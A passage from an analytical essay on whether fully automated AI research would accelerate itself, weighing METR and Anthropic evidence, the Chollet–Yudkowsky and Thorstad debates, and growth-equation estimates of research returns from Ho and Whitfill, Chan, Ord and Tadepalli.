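METR's next publication suggests that something like this is happening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. On the original set of tasks, that length had been doubling every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially,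 but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both tasks rely on human opinion, so they have the same weakness as the tests of taste on research proposals. The first is stronger evidence than the second, because METR's job is to design such tests and it would have used a good one. Designing useful tests is also part of AI research, and a self-improvement loop depends on good tests more than on most things.

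Anthropic's figures are somewhat more encouraging about loosely defined work. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that employees gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded, and employees still chose the problems. OpenAI's evidence is similarly limited, because its "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra describes how much a model could help a researcher, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

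### Whether a closed loop improves only what it measures

Tom Reed thinks the gap between measured tasks and everything else will persist even after AI research is fully automatic. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes his title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
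2. For most work outside coding, companies have no record of people doing the task, only writing about it. Programmers left behind enormous amounts of code, but nobody has left a comparable record of raising money from investors or negotiating with a militia.
3. A loop shut inside a data centre can therefore improve only against the tests it has.
4. Its scores will rise, but much of the gain won't carry over to the outside world. Broad superintelligence has to wait until companies have deployed AI throughout the economy and learned from the results.

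One of Reed's examples is SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Reed says the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

One reply is that future models will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help where there are no examples at all. Another reply is that AI could simulate the missing experience. Reed doubts that a system could tell whether its simulation was accurate, and adds that some of the information doesn't exist in advance, since nobody knows what customers will want until someone offers them a product.

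The strongest objection to Reed's argument is continual learning. Automated researchers would not need to master every job inside the data centre if they could invent a better way of learning on the job, which is how people take up unfamiliar work. Reed says they couldn't judge such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But AI companies already have many kinds of problems, and could develop a method on some and test it on others. Reed is probably right that some outside experience is necessary, but a system that learned quickly might not need much.

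AI companies also aren't shut off from the world, since their models already work for a great many customers. And Reed's argument mostly doesn't apply to recursive self-improvement. AI research is the work for which a data centre produces its own practice problems and results, so a self-improvement loop could become very good at making models that score higher, even if those models were poor negotiators. Reed's point implies that an intelligence explosion would deliver less at first. It is also a reason to interpret METR's doubling narrowly, because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are Anthropic's own.

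### How forecasters responded

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in which improvements to its model moved its forecasts three to five years later than those of April. By spring 2026 the project was moving them earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

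The largest change came five days after METR's assessment. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author who expected such AI soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

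The new forecast is based mainly on the estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, so it is not independent support for METR's finding. It also goes further than that finding. A system that replaces the best researchers would have to choose problems as well as they do, and people were still choosing the problems when research at Anthropic sped up.

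## Human civilization as a precedent for compounding intelligence

The speed-up at Anthropic is too recent to show whether its gains compound, but human civilization has been running a similar loop for thousands of years. Knowledge gives people better tools and more food, which support a larger population with more time to think and add to that knowledge. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion point out that this loop has never led to runaway growth, while their opponents point out that it got humans to the Moon.

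### Chollet's argument from civilization

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests, made the sceptical case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes much of the essay.

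Chollet's premise is that intelligence depends on its situation. Octopuses and humans are each good at their own way of life, but neither is good at solving problems in general. A mind also needs surroundings to learn from, so even a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet adds that people with exceptionally high IQs today don't achieve exceptional control over the world.

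Chollet credits invention to civilization, meaning billions of brains working over thousands of years with the help of books, mathematics and computers. He reasons that since no single person could build a human-level AI, no single AI could build a better one.

Civilization already improves itself, and Chollet describes its progress as "measurably linear". He says physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. One reason is that improving one part of a system turns other parts into bottlenecks. For example, as knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and cover narrower fields. Better AI would be one more improved part, and the rest of the system would hold it back.

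### Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet supports the first claim with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns in them, and the real world has plenty. Where there are patterns, some methods work more widely than others. Someone who always gives heads a 73% chance does well with one particular coin. A rule that goes back to Laplace can learn the bias of any coin:

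chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives 151/227, or about 67%. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while Laplace's rule would keep giving each about 50%. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem doesn't imply that humans are the most general. This part of the reply seems right.

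Yudkowsky also objects to judging what minds can do from the range of human ability, because human brains are all much the same size and design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never come close to building a rocket, but humans, a related species, have built them.

Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to the idea that only civilizations invent. People had built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and in 2017 this DeepMind program surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. The example proves less than he wants, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine the winner of every game, while only some parts of AI research have feedback that good.

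The two also disagree about the historical record. Yudkowsky rejects the claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress, because world economic output has grown exponentially. He accepts that scientific progress has looked roughly linear lately, and blames the way people organize science. But steady exponential growth isn't an explosion, because each doubling takes as long as the last. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.

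The weakest of Chollet's claims is that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if researchers thought 1,000 times faster, with the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster. There is now some evidence against Chollet's claim. METR attributes most of the roughly doubled pace at Anthropic to AI doing research work, which could only have happened if researchers' labour had been limiting progress. Chollet has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, which, according to The Decoder, aims to speed up science with AI that keeps adding abstractions to a library.

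### What humans and chimpanzees suggest about reinvested thought

Four years before the exchange with Chollet, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the question more exactly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He compares this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

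In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations (1.0006^1155 ≈ 2). Each doubling took two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay and the reaction could not grow without them. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, each doubling would have taken a tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of a loop therefore depends on its generation time as well as its return. In AI research, one turn of the loop can include a training run of three months or more.

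Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI to follow the human growth curve, mainly because farming, science and computers made people more productive but never let them build themselves larger, faster or better-designed brains. AI systems can use their gains to improve themselves in these ways. An economy run by unchanging brains may therefore be a poor guide to one in which the brains improve too.

He turns to evolution for evidence about improving brains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', and each step from our ape-like ancestors to modern humans doesn't seem to have taken ten times as long as the one before. The brain also consumes about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, a more efficient design would have let the brain shrink and save energy. Brains grew instead, so better design apparently made additional brain tissue more valuable.

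This is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns over that stretch of evolution. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the next step would be for engineers, who work differently and start from a different design.

Yudkowsky raises a serious objection to his own argument. Humans can use language to pass on what they learn, and chimpanzees mostly can't. If that explains most of the gap between the two species, the gap came from crossing a threshold, and a mind smarter than a human's could not cross it again. He replies that people may have only just crossed it. Speech is slow, every child starts from scratch, and nobody can copy Einstein's skills into someone else. The printing press also brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write. But he concedes that the first 1% of sharing might be worth more than the other 99%.

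### Henrich on the size and connection of populations

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, the skills that each generation learns, slightly improves and passes on. On this account, the size of a population and the connections within it matter more than how clever its members are.

Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary populations. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up with a certain invention in a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it from them half the time. If g is the chance of inventing it alone and n is the number of friends, the share of the population that ends up with the invention, p, settles where

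p = g + (1 − g) × (1 − (1 − p/2)^n)

That gives about 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies, although hardly any Butterfly invented anything.

The historical evidence is less clear. Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argues that its small, isolated population gradually lost skills such as making bone tools because there were too few experts to learn from. Archaeologists dispute that explanation.

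If Henrich is right, the comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence for an intelligence explosion driven by large numbers of AI systems that learn from each other than for one driven by ever-better individual minds.

### Weitzman's model of combining ideas

Henrich's example starts with an existing invention. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models where inventions come from by treating each new idea as a combination of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Edison tried thousands of filament materials with the rest of his light bulb before finding one that worked. The bulb could then become part of other inventions, such as headlights.

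*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on models of innovation, illustrates this with 100 starting ideas. They form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose that 1% of pairs are useful and that people test every pair. The first round adds 49 ideas (rounding down), which can then pair with each other and with the original 100. The process continues like this:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful ideas found |
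|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Now suppose people can test only 20,000 pairs per round. The first three rounds are the same, because there are fewer than 20,000 pairs to test. From the fourth round on, people find 200 useful ideas each time, however many pairs are waiting. After seven rounds they have 1,116 ideas instead of about 1.5 million. This illustrates the main point of Weitzman's paper, that growth in the end depends less on generating ideas than on turning potential ideas into usable ones.

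The capacity to test can also grow, because useful ideas create wealth that pays for more testing. Growth then settles at a steady exponential rate. This fits economic history fairly well. Growth was slow for many centuries, then accelerated, and for about the last hundred years income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate. On this account, Chollet is right that the loop has not exploded recently, but this is because of a shortage of testing, which AI might relieve.

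The model assumes that the useful share stays at 1%, but it may fall. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) lets ideas vary in quality, with very good ones extremely rare. If quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, beating a technology of quality 0 takes two tries on average, beating one of quality 1 takes about six, and beating one of quality 5 takes more than three million. In Jones's model, the number of possible combinations grows just fast enough to offset this difficulty, so growth stays steady. But his model also assumes that sorting through the combinations takes no time or resources. If examining each one did, progress would slow.

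The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl doubt that AI could keep up forever with the growing number of possible combinations of ideas. If an idea can combine any number of others, 266 ideas allow about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Searching them all is impossible, but researchers have never worked that way. In its 2026 proofs, AI combined known results in ways that specialists had missed, and it examined only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

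### What a million copies could add

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model and lets them share everything they learn. In Henrich's terms, every copy has a million friends. Each can learn from the others with little loss, by reading their notes or receiving the same updated parameters. His account therefore predicts a very large gain.

Weitzman's model predicts a large gain only where the copies can both think of ideas and test them. They can do both in mathematics, because checking a proof takes little computing. Testing a new training method takes chips, and a million copies would have to share the same ones. The copies could still help by choosing more promising pairs of ideas to test. If 5% of the pairs they tested were useful instead of 1%, 20,000 tests would yield 1,000 useful ideas instead of 200. In this model, that improvement in research taste has the same effect as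 a fivefold increase in testing capacity.

Yudkowsky expects less from adding more minds alone. Human science seems to gain more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He attributes this mainly to scientific bureaucracy, which need not hold back AI, but another possible reason is that many discoveries have to come one after another. He thinks making minds faster or larger would help more than adding minds, and improving their design would help most.

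Yudkowsky does think that copies would work together better than people do. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of internet users, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but its members could not copy one another's skill. The example is weak, as Yudkowsky admits in a footnote, because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during the game. He used the example again in the MIRI reply without that caveat.

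The larger doubt about copies is that they may all fail in the same way. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt of solving each problem in 60% of a field's problems, and no chance with the other 40%. A thousand attempts at each problem would solve about 38% of them, ten thousand would solve almost 60%, and even a billion would not solve more than 60%. Beyond a certain point, adding a second model with different blind spots helps more than adding any number of further copies. Human populations naturally have some of this variety because people have different upbringings, educations and obsessions.

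In Anthropic's April experiment, the nine research agents settled on similar ideas when they had no starting hints. This reduced their benefit, but they still far outperformed the two human researchers. The reduction might be much larger for a million copies working for years on harder problems.

### An explosion of societies

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science*, predicts that the next intelligence explosion will be social and not come from a single mind improving itself. The essay argues that earlier leaps in intelligence all came from new ways of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to rediscover all of it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some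 thinking into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

Language models, which learn from the written record of all this, continue the series. Evans and colleagues imagine billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the problem and combine the results. They think AI developers should therefore borrow from research on how group size, hierarchy and disagreement affect the results of human teams.

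They also have evidence that one model can hold several points of view. In an earlier study, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 conduct something like a debate while working on a problem, in which different voices question and correct each other. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to debate more without being prompted. This makes it more plausible that copies could divide up a problem and approach it differently. But all the voices come from the same parameters, so they could still share blind spots.

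The history is suggestive, but it consists of a handful of very different events, and we can't infer from it how fast the next one would be. A social intelligence explosion also need not involve many people. A million agents in one company's data centre are a society too, and they could split, argue and recombine in seconds. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky says it matters little whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, if it pursues its goals coherently when seen from outside. Whether the gains compound depends, for a society or a single mind, on what it can improve and how soon it can test the improvements.

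### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the growth that an explosion would require, whoever or whatever produces it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He has five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.
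2. Good ideas become harder to find, as they have in chip design, farming and medicine.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting.

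Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising steeply. World population had been growing faster and faster when a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad finds the opposing arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the claim that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and cites Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer. Thorstad points out that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It cannot show that the proportion would hold over many rounds of self-improvement.

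The fifth reason has become weaker since 2024. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, has been doubling every few months. Chess ratings also understate the gains, because each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds. Still, neither measures how good a system is at improving AI.

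In a closed loop, research effort compounds along with difficulty. This is the best answer to the second reason, Thorstad's argument that even slightly diminishing returns would greatly slow self-improvement over many rounds. Suppose that the first doubling of AI efficiency takes a year, that each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, and that each also doubles the effective AI workforce. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the third takes less than 7 months. After ten doublings, the work is 58 times harder but the workforce is 1,024 times larger, and AI has become about a thousand times more efficient in less than four years.

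If each doubling took more than twice as much work as the last, progress would slow down instead, as it does when r, the returns to research effort, is 0.5. Both cases have diminishing returns, so the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't show which case applies. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. Human history doesn't show which case applies either, because better ideas have never been able to double the number of researchers within a year.

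This answer doesn't address bottlenecks or physical limits, which would eventually stop the doublings. But Thorstad is arguing against growth that continues until machines are far more intelligent than humans. If five years' worth of AI progress happened in six months and then stalled, that would still be an intelligence explosion, and it would be consistent with most of his argument.

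## Models of whether automated research would feed on itself

Whether automated research keeps speeding up depends on which grows faster, the AI workforce or the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have a standard equation for comparing the two, and several researchers have applied it to AI. To look at compounding by itself, suppose AI can already do all AI research, including the parts that now seem to need research taste or new concepts.

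### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β = 1, then once A has doubled, the same research team improves it half as fast in percentage terms.

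While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E grows with A, because a company that doubles the efficiency of its AI can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, must exceed 1.

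Take λ = 1 and r = 1.5, which makes β about 0.67. Each doubling of A requires 2^0.67 ≈ 1.59 times as much work as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 1.59 / 2 ≈ 0.79 times as long. With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43. Each doubling then requires 2.69 times as much work and takes about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go as follows:

| Doubling | Months at r = 1.5 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.7 |
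|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Total | 19.9 | 30.0 | 59.3 |

AI ends up 32 times as efficient in both cases, but it takes 20 months at r = 1.5 and almost five years at r = 0.7.

r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.33, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, rather than 0.79 times.

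### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity was falling in almost every area it examined. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and by a similar amount for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

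Computer chips are their clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. But doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and research productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year.

The same figures imply a high r, even though they seem like bad news for an intelligence explosion. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort on chips has grown by about 6.8% a year, just enough to offset the fall in productivity, so r is roughly 35 / 6.8, or about 5. The equation implies that progress would have accelerated enormously if denser chips had been able to design chips by themselves, but they were only tools for human designers. For the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3%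 a year. If productivity grew by something like 1.5% a year, r would be only about 0.35.

The r of 5 for chips also can't be applied directly to AI. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In an explosion driven by software, only the labour would multiply, so r would be lower.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, objects to the word "harder" in its title. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But doublings are the right measure for automated research, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the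 number of automated researchers that the same chips can run.

### Estimates of r for AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each area and output by how quickly better software had reduced the computing needed for a given result.

| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
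|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. The intervals also don't account for problems with the data. Papers are a crude measure of effort, and ideas cross between fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research, but that research doesn't count as effort in the estimate for language models. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of progress, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

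They therefore tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3 times a year and spending on computing about 3.7 times, while the efficiency of training improved about threefold. Computing took up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so it gets two-thirds of the weight. In natural logarithms, their figures give

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

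This estimate of r is just under 1, about half the estimate from papers on language models. But OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, which probably grew more slowly than its own. Including that research would lower the denominator and raise r.

Chan and colleagues describe further biases in estimates of r, in both directions. Existing estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and including them would raise r. Training runs also grew enormously over the period, and some methods help much more in large runs. An estimate of r that attributes all of those gains to research is too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

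The second bias could nearly halve the estimate of 1.89. According to Forethought's figures, the efficiency of language models would have grown only about half as fast if training runs had stayed small. If the same ratio applied here, the estimate would fall to about 1.0.

In the equation, the automated workforce grows when AI takes less compute to run, but the existing estimates of r are based on reductions in the compute needed to train it. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for both.

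The value of r could easily be above or below 1. The evidence leans towards a value above 1 if computing power keeps growing, but the odds are closer to even if it stays fixed.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three areas, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and reasoned as follows:

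1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the last.
2. For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. They round this up to 9.
3. Better software alone currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so they use 4.5 months for the first doubling.
4. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months, or about a year and a half.

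By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and AI would be 2⁹ = 512 times as efficient as at the start.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation assumes AI does all the research from the first day, r stays constant, and no shortage of computing or data slows progress. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

The λ value of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at about 1.39 stretches the 17 months to about 23, which is still very fast. The value of r matters much more, since at 0.96, the figure from OpenAI's staff and computing, progress would never accelerate.

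The projection is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and full automation would probably bring a sudden jump in the workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

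Putting that jump into the equation gives absurd results. With λ = 1, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast, so a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take about three hours. As Ho and Whitfill observe, even infinitely many excellent researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The equation was built for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Nobody has tested it on anything close to a thousandfold increase in effort, so it is much more useful for showing what r depends on than for predicting dates.

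### Why a vertical asymptote needs ever-shorter rounds

At r = 1.5, the doublings in the first table get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. On a graph, A would climb towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Some people use "singularity" to mean exactly this kind of growth, though hardly anyone expects it in a real system.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the asymptote comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. A company develops, trains and tests a better system, and only then uses it to work on the next one. If the length of a round, called the generation time, is three months, only eight rounds fit into two years, and eight improvements, however large, add up to a finite one.

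An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to fall towards zero, and fast enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI does the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of their speed halves the time that the next doubling takes:

2 years + 1 year + 6 months + 3 months + … = 4 years

If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. Even a fixed gain per round produces an asymptote if the rounds shorten quickly enough, but no gain, however large, produces one if they don't.

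Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, but these probably run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. Others take months, like training a new model, or decades, like replacing the machines that print chips. Ord therefore expects progress to speed up at first, as AI takes over from people and generation times shorten. Progress would then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation times can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

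In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the length of training runs might start to matter around the ninth doubling, which takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, each new model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the one before (six doublings, or 2⁶). Companies could partly get around this by improving a model after its main training, or by making the training itself much shorter.

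An intelligence explosion could happen even without an asymptote. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would still happen every year. Growth can also keep accelerating without one, as in Ord's example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after.

If Ord is right, an explosion is also harder to recognise from data. Whether growth heads for an asymptote depends on the whole course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

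### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the standard equation, A stands for efficiency, and making AI more efficient only has the effect of adding researchers. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, because nothing in the equation represents AI getting smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

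Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing on those tasks. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same computing over more of them, and the automated workforce never grows.

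Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These are again natural logarithms. They mean that each year AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computing as the year before, and the research staff at the leading companies grows to about 2.4 times its size.

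Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI masters short tasks before long ones. Tadepalli infers from how task lengths vary in METR's test set that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the progress that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45.

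Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew fastest, and in none of the fifth where it grew most slowly.

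The most useful measurement would be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten, and the lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is probably less secure than it looks. METR's tasks are well specified, and length is not the only thing that makes research hard. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon, so in this model AI would master it long before a routine coding project that takes a month. Ord similarly notes that the time horizon could become infinite simply because an AI no longer makes mistakes on tasks like METR's, and that the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

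### Effort and the kind of idea that research needs

All these models measure research by its quantity. Ideas can get harder to find, but only gradually, so more effort always produces more progress. None of the models includes the possibility that the next advance needs a different kind of idea from the last.

The omission affects the estimates of r as well as the theory. Past progress includes the breakthroughs people made. When Ho and Whitfill count papers on language models, the paper that introduced the transformer counts as one among thousands, but its effects make up a large part of the progress they measure. Projecting their r into the future therefore assumes that automated researchers would come up with ideas like the transformer as often as people did for the same effort.

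As a rough calculation, if the same effort had produced only the 28% of progress that Gundlach and colleagues did not trace to the transformer, an r of 1.89 would fall to about 0.5. The two studies measure progress differently, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a drop of that size would make the loop slow down instead of accelerate.

The omission could also make the models underestimate how fast progress would be. Chan and colleagues note that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, making AI smarter would help much more than running more copies of it, and the true r would be higher than the estimates. Tadepalli's model treats better research taste than any person's as just another gain in efficiency, so it leaves out most of what might happen if AI developed such taste.

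Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closest to including new kinds of idea. In this model, a research paradigm such as the transformer has only so much room for improvement, and progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = boost to later research from a small improvement / rate at which progress gets harder

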